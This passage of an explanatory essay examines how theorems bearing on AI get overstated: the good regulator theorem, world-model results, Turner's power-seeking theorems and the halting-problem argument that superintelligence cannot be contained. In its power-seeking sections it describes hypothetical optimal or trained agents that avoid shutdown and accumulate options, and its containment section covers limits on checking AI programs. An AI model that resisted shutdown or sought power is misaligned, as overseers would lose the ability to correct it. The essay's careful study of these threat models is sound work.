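Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero. This criterion measures only constancy, so a thermostat that reliably holds a house at 45°C gets a perfect score.

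According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S (the system's states) to R (the regulator's actions), so each state leads to one definite action. "Simplest" means the rule contains no randomness, and "model" means that this mapping exists.

The proof first shows that, in each state, every action an optimal regulator uses leads to the same outcome. Suppose instead that some of these actions led to outcome A and others to outcome B. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more lopsided and so lower their entropy. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already has the lowest entropy possible. The proof then keeps one of the actions used in each state and drops the others, which doesn't change any outcome. This leaves a rule with no randomness, which is a mapping from states to actions.

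### A window blind that models the weather

Suppose the regulator can open or shut a blackout blind on a bedroom window. Outside there is sun, cloud or night, each a third of the time. The room is always dark when the blind is shut. When the blind is open, the room is bright in sun, grey under cloud and dark at night.

| Rule for the blind | Room in sun / cloud / night | Entropy (bits) | A "model" of the sky? |
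|---|---|---|---|
| Always shut | dark / dark / dark | 0 | yes |
| Shut by day, open at night | dark / dark / dark | 0 | yes |
| Shut by day, coin toss at night | dark / dark / dark | 0 | no |
| Always open | bright / grey / dark | 1.58 | yes |
| Coin toss every time | varies / varies / dark | 1.25 | no |

The first three rules are optimal because they always keep the room dark. The third is the kind of exception that Conant and Ashby acknowledge. It works as well as the other two, but its coin toss at night is unnecessary. Removing the coin toss leaves one of the first two rules, and both are mappings from states to actions, so the theorem holds.

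We can carry out the first rule by nailing the blind to the window frame. The nailed blind has no sensor, memory or moving parts, but it is still a model of the sky by the proof's definition, because it assigns an action to every state (the same one each time). Any rule without randomness meets this definition, so the always-open blind is also a model, even though it is the worst regulator in the table.

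The word "model" creates a formalization gap here, and Conant and Ashby knew that they were near one. They list several possible definitions of a model and concede that somebody could make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. They also write that the title needs qualifications, and after the proof they state that not all optimal regulators are models. But their own summaries are bolder:

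| Place in the paper | Claim | Change from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states | none |
| Title | Every good regulator must be a model of the system | drops "simplest", weakens "optimal" to "good" and replaces "function" with "model" |
| Abstract | Any regulator that is maximally successful and simple must be isomorphic with the system | keeps both conditions, but "isomorphic" usually means a one-to-one match |
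| Last page | The brain must model its environment | applies the mathematics to an organ without showing that it meets the conditions |

The abstract limits the claim about the brain to brains that are "successful and efficient", and the last page has a parenthesis about regulators that conform to "the qualifications given". Yet the paper ends with the claim that the brain "must" model its environment and that there can no longer be any question about it. The brain may well do so, but any reason the theorem gives for thinking so would apply equally to the nailed blind.

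### How later writers cite it

The post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper had over 1,700 citations by late 2024, and calls the original "notoriously unfriendly to readers". Being widely cited but hard to read makes it easier for a paper's title to be taken for its result. Anyone can understand this title in a few seconds, but several mathematically trained readers have been unable to follow the notation in the proof.

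Some papers give both the slogan and the theorem. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) introduces the result as the assertion that effective controllers "must internally model their environment". The next sentence is a formal statement that omits the word "internally" and applies only to regulators that are "maximally simple" among the optimal ones. The paper then notes that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which real agents lack. A reader who copies only the introductory sentence leaves out these conditions.

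Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, want to use the theorem as a tool for designing AI. Their abstract describes one-to-one mappings between regulator and system. The theorem doesn't require these. The nailed blind, for example, maps three states to one action. This reading may come from the word "isomorphic" in the 1970 abstract.

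An undated web page, *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model*, at first keeps the simplicity condition, saying that a regulator that works well and has no "unused machinery" has built a model. Two sentences later it drops the condition and says the model follows from "being a good regulator at all". "Unused machinery" is also a loose paraphrase of the condition, because the proof removes only randomness. A deterministic regulator could contain any amount of useless equipment and still count as simplest.

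The theorem can be cited briefly and accurately. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) reports that Conant and Ashby proved a theorem "which they interpret as saying" that a minimal regulator must be a model, a wording that separates the proof from its interpretation. The paper adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings, so it doesn't seem immediately useful for neural networks. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) is also carefully worded. It calls Conant and Ashby's title sentence a "classical cybernetics statement" before setting up its own version, in which regulators and worlds are computer programs.

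These examples don't show how common each kind of citation is. To find out, someone would have to do a count like Leung's and check each of the 1,700 works for the words "optimal" and "simplest".

### Repairs to the theorem

The paper's best-known critic in AI alignment is John Wentworth, whose post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says it may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He points out that a regulator could count as a model just by copying the system's state as its output. He also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so it never has to infer anything. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022), by a reader who came to the paper through Wentworth's post, calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

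Wentworth's repair has two parts. In the first, he gives the regulator only indirect evidence, such as a barometer reading, and requires it to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the results. If two readings imply the same probabilities for the weather, the best action is the same for both. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves *as if* it worked out those probabilities and then acted on them. It may not actually do so, because a lookup table from readings to actions would work just as well. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) later extended this work to systems in which chance also affects the outcome.

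The second part forces the regulator to store something. For example, a hotel porter might read the barometer in the morning, write a note and go home. In the evening another porter, who has only the note, must decide whether to accept a guest's bet on rain. The guest may offer any odds. If two barometer readings imply different chances of rain, say 30% and 40%, some odds make the bet worth taking in one case and not in the other, so the note must distinguish the two readings. If the note must also be as short as possible, it shouldn't distinguish readings that imply the same chance. It then records only the probability of rain, in whatever code the porters choose.

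This note is a model in a much more ordinary sense, because it holds information about the weather that somebody can use for many purposes. Wentworth's result requires four conditions: the regulator makes optimal decisions, information arrives in at least two stages, the regulator stores no more information than it needs, and the problems it may face, depending on the later information, are varied enough that every difference in the probabilities matters. If the guest only ever asks for the blind to be shut, the last condition fails and the note can be blank.

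One reader overstated even this repair in the comments under the post, impressed that mathematics could prove that neural networks trained on very complex real-world tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". The reader hedged with "provable-given-plausible-conditions", admitted being unable to check the mathematics, and invited objections. But the conditions include optimal decisions and minimal storage, and Wentworth doesn't show that training produces either one.

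Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that Conant and Ashby did not prove the claim in their title, even on their own terms, and want a theorem that covers every good regulator. They call a regulator good if the combined system of agent and environment can start in some set of acceptable states and never leave it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives sensory input.

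This restores the word "every", but Virgo and colleagues state in their abstract that the observer supplies the interpretation and that the model may be trivial. An observer could credit the nailed blind with the belief that the sky is sunny, cloudy or dark, a belief that it never revises. The theorem therefore covers the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo and colleagues have proved something close to the 1970 title by defining "has a model" very weakly.

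### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that resembles the slogan but has much stronger support. They showed that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can calculate a *world model* from its choices. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

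The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must never change. The agent must see the full state and handle goals made of up to n steps in sequence, where n is greater than one, including goals of the form "do this or that". On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

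To see why this agent gives away what it knows, suppose that it can toss a biased coin. We tell it to pick one of two bets on the next 100 tosses: at most 20 heads, or more than 20. A competent agent picks the likelier bet. We then ask again with 21 heads as the dividing line, then 22, and so on. If the agent switches bets at around 60, the coin probably lands heads about 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues use either-or goals in this way to recover each transition probability P, and they prove that the error is at most

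√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is still about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the hypotheses while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

The nailed blind doesn't meet these hypotheses, because it can't make the room bright on request. As in Wentworth's repair, the result depends mostly on the range of tasks. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection to Conant and Ashby that the blind illustrates, noting that a policy that takes one action in every state would count as a model.

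"Contain" still needs care, because the theorem shows only that the agent's full set of responses determines the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that some part of the agent represents them or that the agent consults them when it plans, and Richens and colleagues list this among the limitations. They also leave open what happens when an agent sees only part of its environment, as is usual outside games and simulations.

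Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first action. Even when such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. They prove this by constructing an agent whose choices are optimal whatever those probabilities are, and conclude that myopic agents don't need a world model.

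Their experiments suggest that the main result holds more widely than its assumptions guarantee. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formal bound guaranteed nothing, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Experiments in one small artificial environment don't establish whether this extends to a language model booking flights.

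The abstract summarizes the result fairly. It limits the claim to agents "capable of generalizing to multi-step goal-directed tasks", though it omits the conditions on the environment. Richens and Everitt's earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) also makes a generic claim in its title, while its abstract specifies agents that perform well under a large set of changes to their environment. The heading "No model-free path to general agents" in the 2025 paper's discussion section is also defensible if "general" keeps its technical meaning.

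The lay summary on the conference page for *General agents need world models*, the paper's published title, overstates the result by saying that there is "no capability without understanding" and that agents "can't do things unless they learn an accurate model of the task". The second theorem contradicts this, since a myopic agent can act optimally without such a model. "Understanding" also goes beyond the mathematics, because the paper makes no deeper claims about what an agent knows. The people most likely to rely on a lay summary are also the least able to notice these problems.

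The later title replaces "need" with "contain". "Need" suggests that an agent relies on its world model to act, which the theorem leaves open, so "contain" is closer to what Richens and colleagues proved. The title still reduces all the conditions on the agent to the word "general", and it doesn't mention the environment.

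## Power-seeking: what was proved about optimal policies

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to seek power whatever its final goal is. A system trying to cure a disease and a system trying to make paperclips could both use money and computers, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argues that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, answer that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired an instinct to survive or dominate.

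Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to clarify this debate with theorems. They revised it heavily before the final version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper proves, roughly, that in a finite Markov decision process with certain symmetries, optimal policies seek power for most reward functions. Almost every term in that statement, including "most", has a technical definition.

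### States, rewards and optimal policies

A *Markov decision process* models an agent that makes a series of choices. The agent is always in one of a list of *states*, and in each state it picks from a list of *actions*. Where an action leads depends on fixed transition probabilities, as in the theorem about world models, and not on earlier events. "Finite" means that both lists come to an end. The agent always knows which state it is in.

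A *reward function* assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Later rewards usually count for less because the model multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ, the *discount rate*, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps away is worth 1 now. If γ is 0.99, the same reward is worth about 7.8, and the agent is called *farsighted*.

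A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy yields a larger discounted total reward. This condition is demanding because the policy must do at least as well as every other possible policy, including those nobody could find in practice.

### POWER on a small graph

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they write their formal version in capitals. To find the POWER of a state, we draw a reward function at random and work out the best discounted total that an agent starting there could collect. We subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. Then we average over many draws and rescale the answer to a reward per step:

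POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the best total from s.

The paper works this out on a small graph, where each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. One state is a dead end. An agent there collects the same reward R forever, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R and rescaling leaves R, which is ½ on average.

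Another part of the graph has two connected rooms, and the agent can stay in either. It picks the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers fall below x is x², which makes that average ⅔. (With n rooms to choose from, it would be n/(n + 1).) A third part of the graph is the same, except that the agent has to leave one of the two rooms as soon as it enters. In effect, it can then choose between the two rooms only on every other step.

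| Where the agent starts | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One room to stay in, one to leave at once | (⅔ + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Two rooms to stay in | ⅔ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

One action *seeks* POWER compared with another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. This definition doesn't involve motives, rivals or humans. For example, an agent seeks POWER when it walks into the part of a building with more rooms.

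POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which gives some odd results. Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, although it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with two corridors. In the first, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. The second has three end states, but two of them each require one exact action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. With uniform random rewards, the second corridor has more POWER, ¾ against ⅔. But an agent still learning the environment will almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so for that agent the second corridor has an average value of only ½. The paper offers a second definition of POWER for such limited agents.

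### What "most" counts

The POWER of a state depends on the distribution from which we draw reward functions. If only the dead end ever carries a reward, it has the most POWER on the graph. Turner and colleagues therefore used a counting argument to say that power-seeking is typical without choosing a particular distribution.

Suppose an agent can go left to end state A, or go right and then choose between end states B and C. It is so farsighted that only the end state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to A, B and C. A gets the 10 in two of them, so the agent should go left in those two and right in the other four. The same is true for any three different rewards.

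The paper defines "most" by counts of this kind. We take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and shuffle the labels on the states in every possible way. Going right is optimal "for most" if, in every such family of shuffles, at least as many cases favour right as favour left. A tie is enough, so if going right led only to B, each direction would be favoured in half the shuffles and the definition would hold for both.

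The proof swaps the rewards of A and B, which turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right and never turns two different functions into the same one. At least as many reward functions must therefore favour right as favour left. The *symmetry condition* guarantees that such a swap exists. It concerns the agent's long-run possibilities, meaning the states where it can settle or the loops it can repeat forever. It requires that the states can be relabelled so that all the long-run possibilities after going left match part of those after going right, and that the two sets don't overlap. When both requirements hold and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, going right is optimal for most reward functions and also seeks POWER. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for every discount rate, but it needs a much closer match, which covers the steps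 along the way as well as the destinations.

Shutdown fits the condition easily, because a shut-down agent stays in one state forever. With one shutdown state and ten other end states, shutdown has the highest reward in only one shuffle out of eleven. The shutdown case is the part of the work that matters most for AI safety. According to the paper's abstract, the symmetries "exist in many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed".

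Turner has also applied the theory to noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent. Each final grid gets a random reward, so optimal play may well mean losing, unlike the perfect play described earlier. In one position, five moves end the game at once, and a sixth leads to five other final grids. The sixth move is optimal for half of the goals, and each of the others for a tenth. A farsighted agent with a random goal therefore tends to keep the game going.

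Engineers don't choose goals by shuffling labels. An engineer who wants a robot to stop on command can attach a high reward to stopping, and that reward function is one of the minority that the theorem allows not to lead to power-seeking. The paper's abstract mentions that its claim about "most prior beliefs" includes cases where we know the reward function. A hurried reader could take this to mean that even a known, carefully chosen reward function leads to power-seeking, but the claim is only that most shuffled versions of that function do.

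Turner answered that random goals are a warning about goals in general. If typing random strings usually made your computer explode, you wouldn't start typing your thesis until you understood why. That seems a good reason for caution, but it is an argument by analogy. It depends on how closely a well-chosen reward function resembles a random one, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### From "provably" to "often"

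The paper began in 2019 as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, and its early text was much bolder. It covered only environments without chance events and assumed that rewards in different states follow the same distribution. Its conclusion nevertheless inferred that, for most real-world agents trained by reinforcement learning, farsighted optimal behaviour would be "malign". The paper itself, rather than a later summary, made the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the real world.

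The bold conclusion rested on a theorem linking the chance that a route through the environment is optimal to the route's "contribution" to the agent's POWER. With uniform random rewards, a route that contributes 100 times as much POWER as another is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. A route's contribution is the chance that the route is optimal, multiplied by the average reward when it is. Because the contribution is calculated from that chance, the theorem doesn't independently show that agents favour routes with more power, although it may sound as if it does.

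Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, two AI safety researchers, noticed the problem within weeks. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, conceded it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a follow-up on an AI safety research forum, calling the relationship "a bit tautological". The proofs were correct as far as anyone knew, but Turner had misinterpreted them.

The follow-up includes an example that Shah suggested. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school you can still go to college. Trade school therefore leaves all three careers open and gives you more power than college does. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the trade-school career is the best one only a third of the time. The other two thirds of the time, going straight to college is best.

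TurnTrout wrote that this example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek out the future states with the most power. The final version of the paper has an appendix on the same problem, "Seeking POWER can be a detour". In its counterexample, one action leads to a state with POWER ¾ and another to a state with POWER ⅔, but the first is optimal with probability ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔. The later symmetry theorem avoids this problem because it applies only when the two sets of long-run possibilities do not overlap. They overlap in the college example, since trade school also leads to both of the college careers.

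Turner promised to soften the language of the forum post that had introduced the paper. Its title later changed from *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs* (Markov decision processes) to *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*. "Provably" was accurate about the mathematics but wrong about the interpretation. "Often" implies that there are exceptions, without indicating where to expect them.

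The paper's own title changed in the other direction, dropping the word "farsighted", which was a hypothesis, without adding any mention of symmetry. Turner and colleagues had some excuse for this, since a few of their newer results hold for any discount rate, but the results on shutdown still require an agent that gives heavy weight to distant rewards. Replacing "agents" with "policies" was an improvement, because a policy is plainly a mathematical object, while many readers will picture an agent as a robot or a chatbot.

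Meanwhile, the paper's text became far more careful. Turner and colleagues state the symmetries as a condition in the final abstract, and in the introduction they make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power. In the conclusion they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't see everything. They add that their "results do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power."

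### The argument over the title

Despite these caveats, a commenter called ofer warned in 2021 that the title could give the impression that the paper proves a core argument for existential risk from AI, and recommended that nobody cite it as a formal proof of such an argument. Ofer added that an influential critic of AI safety work seemed to have concluded from an earlier version that the paper formalised the instrumental convergence thesis.

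Turner agreed with the advice but thought it was out of date, because the critic had read what was practically a different paper. The new version had warnings in its introduction, discussion and conclusion. Turner claimed that it was hedged more carefully than most other work, and said that at some point hedging becomes excessive.

In the same thread, ofer made the more technical complaint that it was hard to tell which environments the main claim covers. The paper has around 19 non-trivial definitions, and a reader needs many of them to check the symmetry condition. To show the difficulty, ofer described a car on a one-way street with five places to stop, the last of which represents shutdown. At each place the car can stay or move on, but never go back.

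Staying put always seeks POWER because it keeps the most options open. But a farsighted car at the first stop should drive on in four fifths of the shuffles, staying only if that stop has the highest reward of the five. At the second stop it should drive on in three quarters of the shuffles, and at the third in two thirds. An optimal policy therefore usually gives up options, and each move takes the car closer to shutdown.

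Turner replied that the theorem doesn't cover the choice between staying and driving on, because the two sets of possible destinations overlap, as they do in the college example. The theory applies instead to where the car ends up, which for most reward functions is somewhere other than the last stop. Turner also accepted that the paper should explain the condition about overlap better. The reply is correct, but readers can't tell from the abstract's phrase "certain environmental symmetries" that a simple street might lack them.

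Randomness can also prevent the proof from applying. The paper uses Pac-Man as an example of an environment where most optimal policies avoid dying. In ofer's variant, at least one ghost moves at random. Dying immediately leads to one particular end state for certain, but a player who survives can't be sure of reaching any particular one. Relabelling states can't make a certain outcome uncertain, so, ofer argued, the match that the proof requires doesn't exist. Optimal players may still avoid the ghosts for most goals, but showing this would take a different proof.

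Whether the title is acceptable depends on who reads it. Turner's caveats protect people who open the paper but do little for those who see only the title in a list of references. The Cardiff trial of press releases suggests that later writers rarely restore a missing caveat. The title could have included one more condition, as in "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power in Symmetric Environments". That is duller, but it would at least have made readers wonder what a symmetric environment is.

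The word "power" affects the message more than any of the missing conditions do. Another commenter noted that the same theorems could have supported a reassuring story, in which AI systems should be expected to avoid irreversible changes because optimal policies tend to keep their options open. The commenter didn't think this framing was any better than Turner's. But a paper called "Optimal Policies Tend To Avoid Irreversible Changes" could have had the same proofs, and it would have been of little use to people who cite theorems as evidence of danger.

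Even the reassuring version would need careful wording. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in a room the robot has to cross, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. When ofer objected that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one, Turner narrowed the claim. Most agents will not break the vase *immediately*, but they may well break it later.

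### Careful and loose retellings

The theorem has four separable conditions, which makes it a good test for the checklist that the medical studies suggested. A faithful retelling should specify that the setting is a Markov decision process, the policy is optimal, the environment has certain symmetries, and the claim covers most reward functions, not all.

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the result in a talk on existential risk at Harvard in March 2022. He said one can basically show that for a large class of objectives, a system optimizing them has a strong reason to "get to the states that give them many more options". Turner's 2022 sequel, which extends the theorems, opens by summarizing the earlier work as showing that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open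 and staying alive.

| Retelling | Markov decision process | Optimal policy | Symmetry | Most reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the 2021 paper | no | yes | no | "tend to" |
| Abstract of the 2021 paper | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Abstract of the 2022 sequel | partly ("fully observable") | yes | no | yes |
| Carlsmith's talk | partly ("an environment") | yes ("optimizing") | no | "a large class" |

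Summaries leave out the symmetry condition, which is the hardest to explain. Without it the claim is false, as the one-way street example shows. The sequel's summary also drops it, although Turner knew the condition well, so ignorance of the mathematics can't fully explain the omission. Another reason may be that an abstract has to get to its new results quickly.

Carlsmith's sentence also changes the conclusion to a tendency to head for states with many more options, which is very close to the theorem that Turner gave up in 2019 because of the college example. A commenter who quoted the sentence under the transcript asked whether Carlsmith understood the main theorems and knew which environments they apply to, and suspected that very few people did. But the sentence was a spoken aside, and Carlsmith's case doesn't depend on it. He argues informally that power is useful for many objectives,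 and estimates the risk by multiplying probabilities for six premises, none of which is a theorem.

Retellings can also turn a count into a probability. John Wentworth, who also criticized Conant and Ashby's title, reviewed Turner's original post and praised it for proving that instrumental convergence is highly probable under a wide range of conditions. "Highly probable" is right if reward functions are drawn at random from a suitable distribution, but the probability that an AI system people actually build will seek power depends on how they choose and train it. A reader who sees only the word "probable" can't tell which probability is meant. Other retellings drop both the quantifier and the conditions. For example, one machine-written entry calls power-seeking "formally proven".

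Wentworth mainly criticized the model, a Markov decision process, which treats each state of the world as a single unit with no internal parts. The theorems therefore can't explain why money or energy in particular should be worth having. He would prefer to start from how the world is structured. In a strategy game, players can build or destroy almost anything given time, but only by spending resources, so a few resource counts determine most of what can happen much later. Anyone who wants to affect the distant future will compete for those resources. Turner agreed that the theory needed a complementary account of this kind.

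### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner later became one of the paper's harsher critics. In May 2023 he added a note to the original post describing it as beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He put similar warnings on related posts and added disclaimers to the paper itself, though he has said he remains proud of it.

Turner objects to how the paper treats reward. In the paper, reward is what the agent pursues, because an optimal policy by definition collects as much of it as possible. In actual training, reward is a signal used to adjust the system so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more common. A system rewarded for finishing tasks may pick up habits that finish tasks, but it doesn't follow that it cares about the reward or would find some extreme plan for getting more. Turner now considers the focus on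 optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, even when every condition in the theorem is stated correctly. This problem is more serious than omitting one of the theorem's conditions, because even an accurate summary would leave most readers with the wrong picture of how AI systems come to behave as they do.

The 2022 sequel drops the assumptions that policies are optimal, that the agent sees everything and that it has finitely many options. It relies instead on *retargetability*, which means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choices from one outcome to another. In the example with end states A, B and C, the swap works because an optimal agent's choice changes when the rewards are swapped. The choice of an agent that always picks the *worst* end state changes too. That agent goes left when A has the lowest reward, which is true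 in two of the six cases, and right in the other four. The counting argument therefore applies to agents that minimise their reward as well as to agents that maximise it. It also covers some agents that settle for a good enough result or choose partly at random. It does not cover an agent that goes left whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

This makes the sequel more likely to apply to real systems, and Turner considers it the better paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine-learning researchers. Its results for agents trained by reinforcement learning still depend on modelling assumptions, and "most" still refers to a count of settings, which developers don't choose at random. Turner had mixed feelings about publicising the paper because he had come to think the usual worries about AI systems as maximisers were subtly misguided, and he feared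 it would encourage them.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. Training doesn't settle how much such a goal values situations that never came up, so those values can be swapped and the goal will still fit the training rewards. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown is likely to avoid shutdown. This answers part of the complaint about random goals, since training has already ruled out many of them. But it assumes that training produces an agent with a goal, which is one of the things Turner later questioned.

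### What the theorems support

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the general claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), using a more abstract framework from decision theory. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he doubts that this idea will always help us predict what an agent will do, because we often can't rank the agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, it is hard to say whether a billion dollars or the loyalty of a small army gives you more power until we know what you plan to do with it. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal.

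This fits the mathematics well, since Turner's theorem also compares options without reference to the agent's goal. But the theorem applies only when the options match in the way its symmetry condition requires. The comparison is easy in the shutdown case because shutdown leaves the agent with nothing further to do, but most decisions a real system faces are less lopsided.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, is more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2026), he raises five challenges to using the leading theorems as support for the fear that artificial agents will seek power and disempower humanity. Proving that an agent tends to keep its options open does not prove that it would take control away from people. POWER doesn't distinguish between the two, since it rises even when an agent only gains access to a second room.

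## Containment: from an undecidability proof to a press release

In January 2021 a German research institute announced that people would not be able to control a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any human. The proof behind the announcement takes two short paragraphs and relies on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or *halt*, and others run forever. A program that only prints "hello" halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs forever. The *halting problem* is to write one program, a halting checker, that takes any program and its input and always gives a correct answer about whether that program halts.

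Turing proved that no such checker exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose we had a halting checker. We could use it to build a program called Contrary, which takes a program's code as input. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own code, then does the opposite. It loops forever if the checker answers "halts" and stops if the checker answers "runs forever".

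Now we feed Contrary its own code. If the checker's answer is "halts", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary halts. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single program answers it correctly for every input. An undecidable question about programs may still be easy to answer for particular ones, such as a program that only prints "hello".

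### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends Turing's result from halting to harm. It uses a hypothetical function, Harm, that takes any program and its input and returns "true" if running the program will harm humans and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control, blocks the program when Harm returns "true" and runs it otherwise.

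They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things:

```
run T on input I
harm humans
```

The second line runs only if the first line finishes. T can't hurt anybody by itself, because the proof treats it as a calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts. If Harm were always right, we could find out whether any program halts by putting it in the first line and running Harm on the result. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program, so a perfect Harm function can't exist.

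The paper's Theorem 1 reads, "The harming problem is undecidable." This means no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, that it may receive any input, and that at least one of its operations harms humans. They conclude that the "containment problem" is incomputable. None of these assumptions involves intelligence. A home computer with unlimited memory would meet them if one of its commands could hurt somebody, so the proof would apply to it too, although the paper's title, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained", mentions only superintelligence.

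The paper also defines "containable". A machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Locking a computer in a room with the power off would be containment in everyday speech, but not under the paper's definition, because it also blocks harmless actions.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives an example that amounts to one line:

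```
print("I am not dangerous")
```

This program prints a sentence and stops. It has no loop and no harmful operation, so we can certify it harmless by reading it. We can also tell whether many versions of HaltHarm are harmful. For example, HaltHarm is harmful if T counts to ten and stops, and harmless if T plainly loops forever.

Other short programs are much harder to certify. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has yet proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify the program today, but a proof would show that it is harmless.

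The theorem also allows a checker that can answer "not shown safe". Such a checker might spend an hour searching for a proof that a program is harmless and refuse the program if it finds none. It would approve the one-line program, refuse the Goldbach program, and never approve a harmful one. But it would also refuse some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable set of rules has gaps like this. If the rules take n bits to write down, they fail to approve some acceptable program only about n bits long.

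Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and found that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is only partly reassuring, since a hostile AI would submit adversarial programs, though a checker that rejects everything it can't clear would reject those too.

The theorem is about predicting harm from a program's code, so it doesn't cover physical limits on a machine. An operator might still cut the power when the machine attempts something harmful, or never connect it to anything dangerous. The proof itself depends on isolation working. If T could hurt people while isolated, HaltHarm might do harm whether or not T halted, and the argument would fail.

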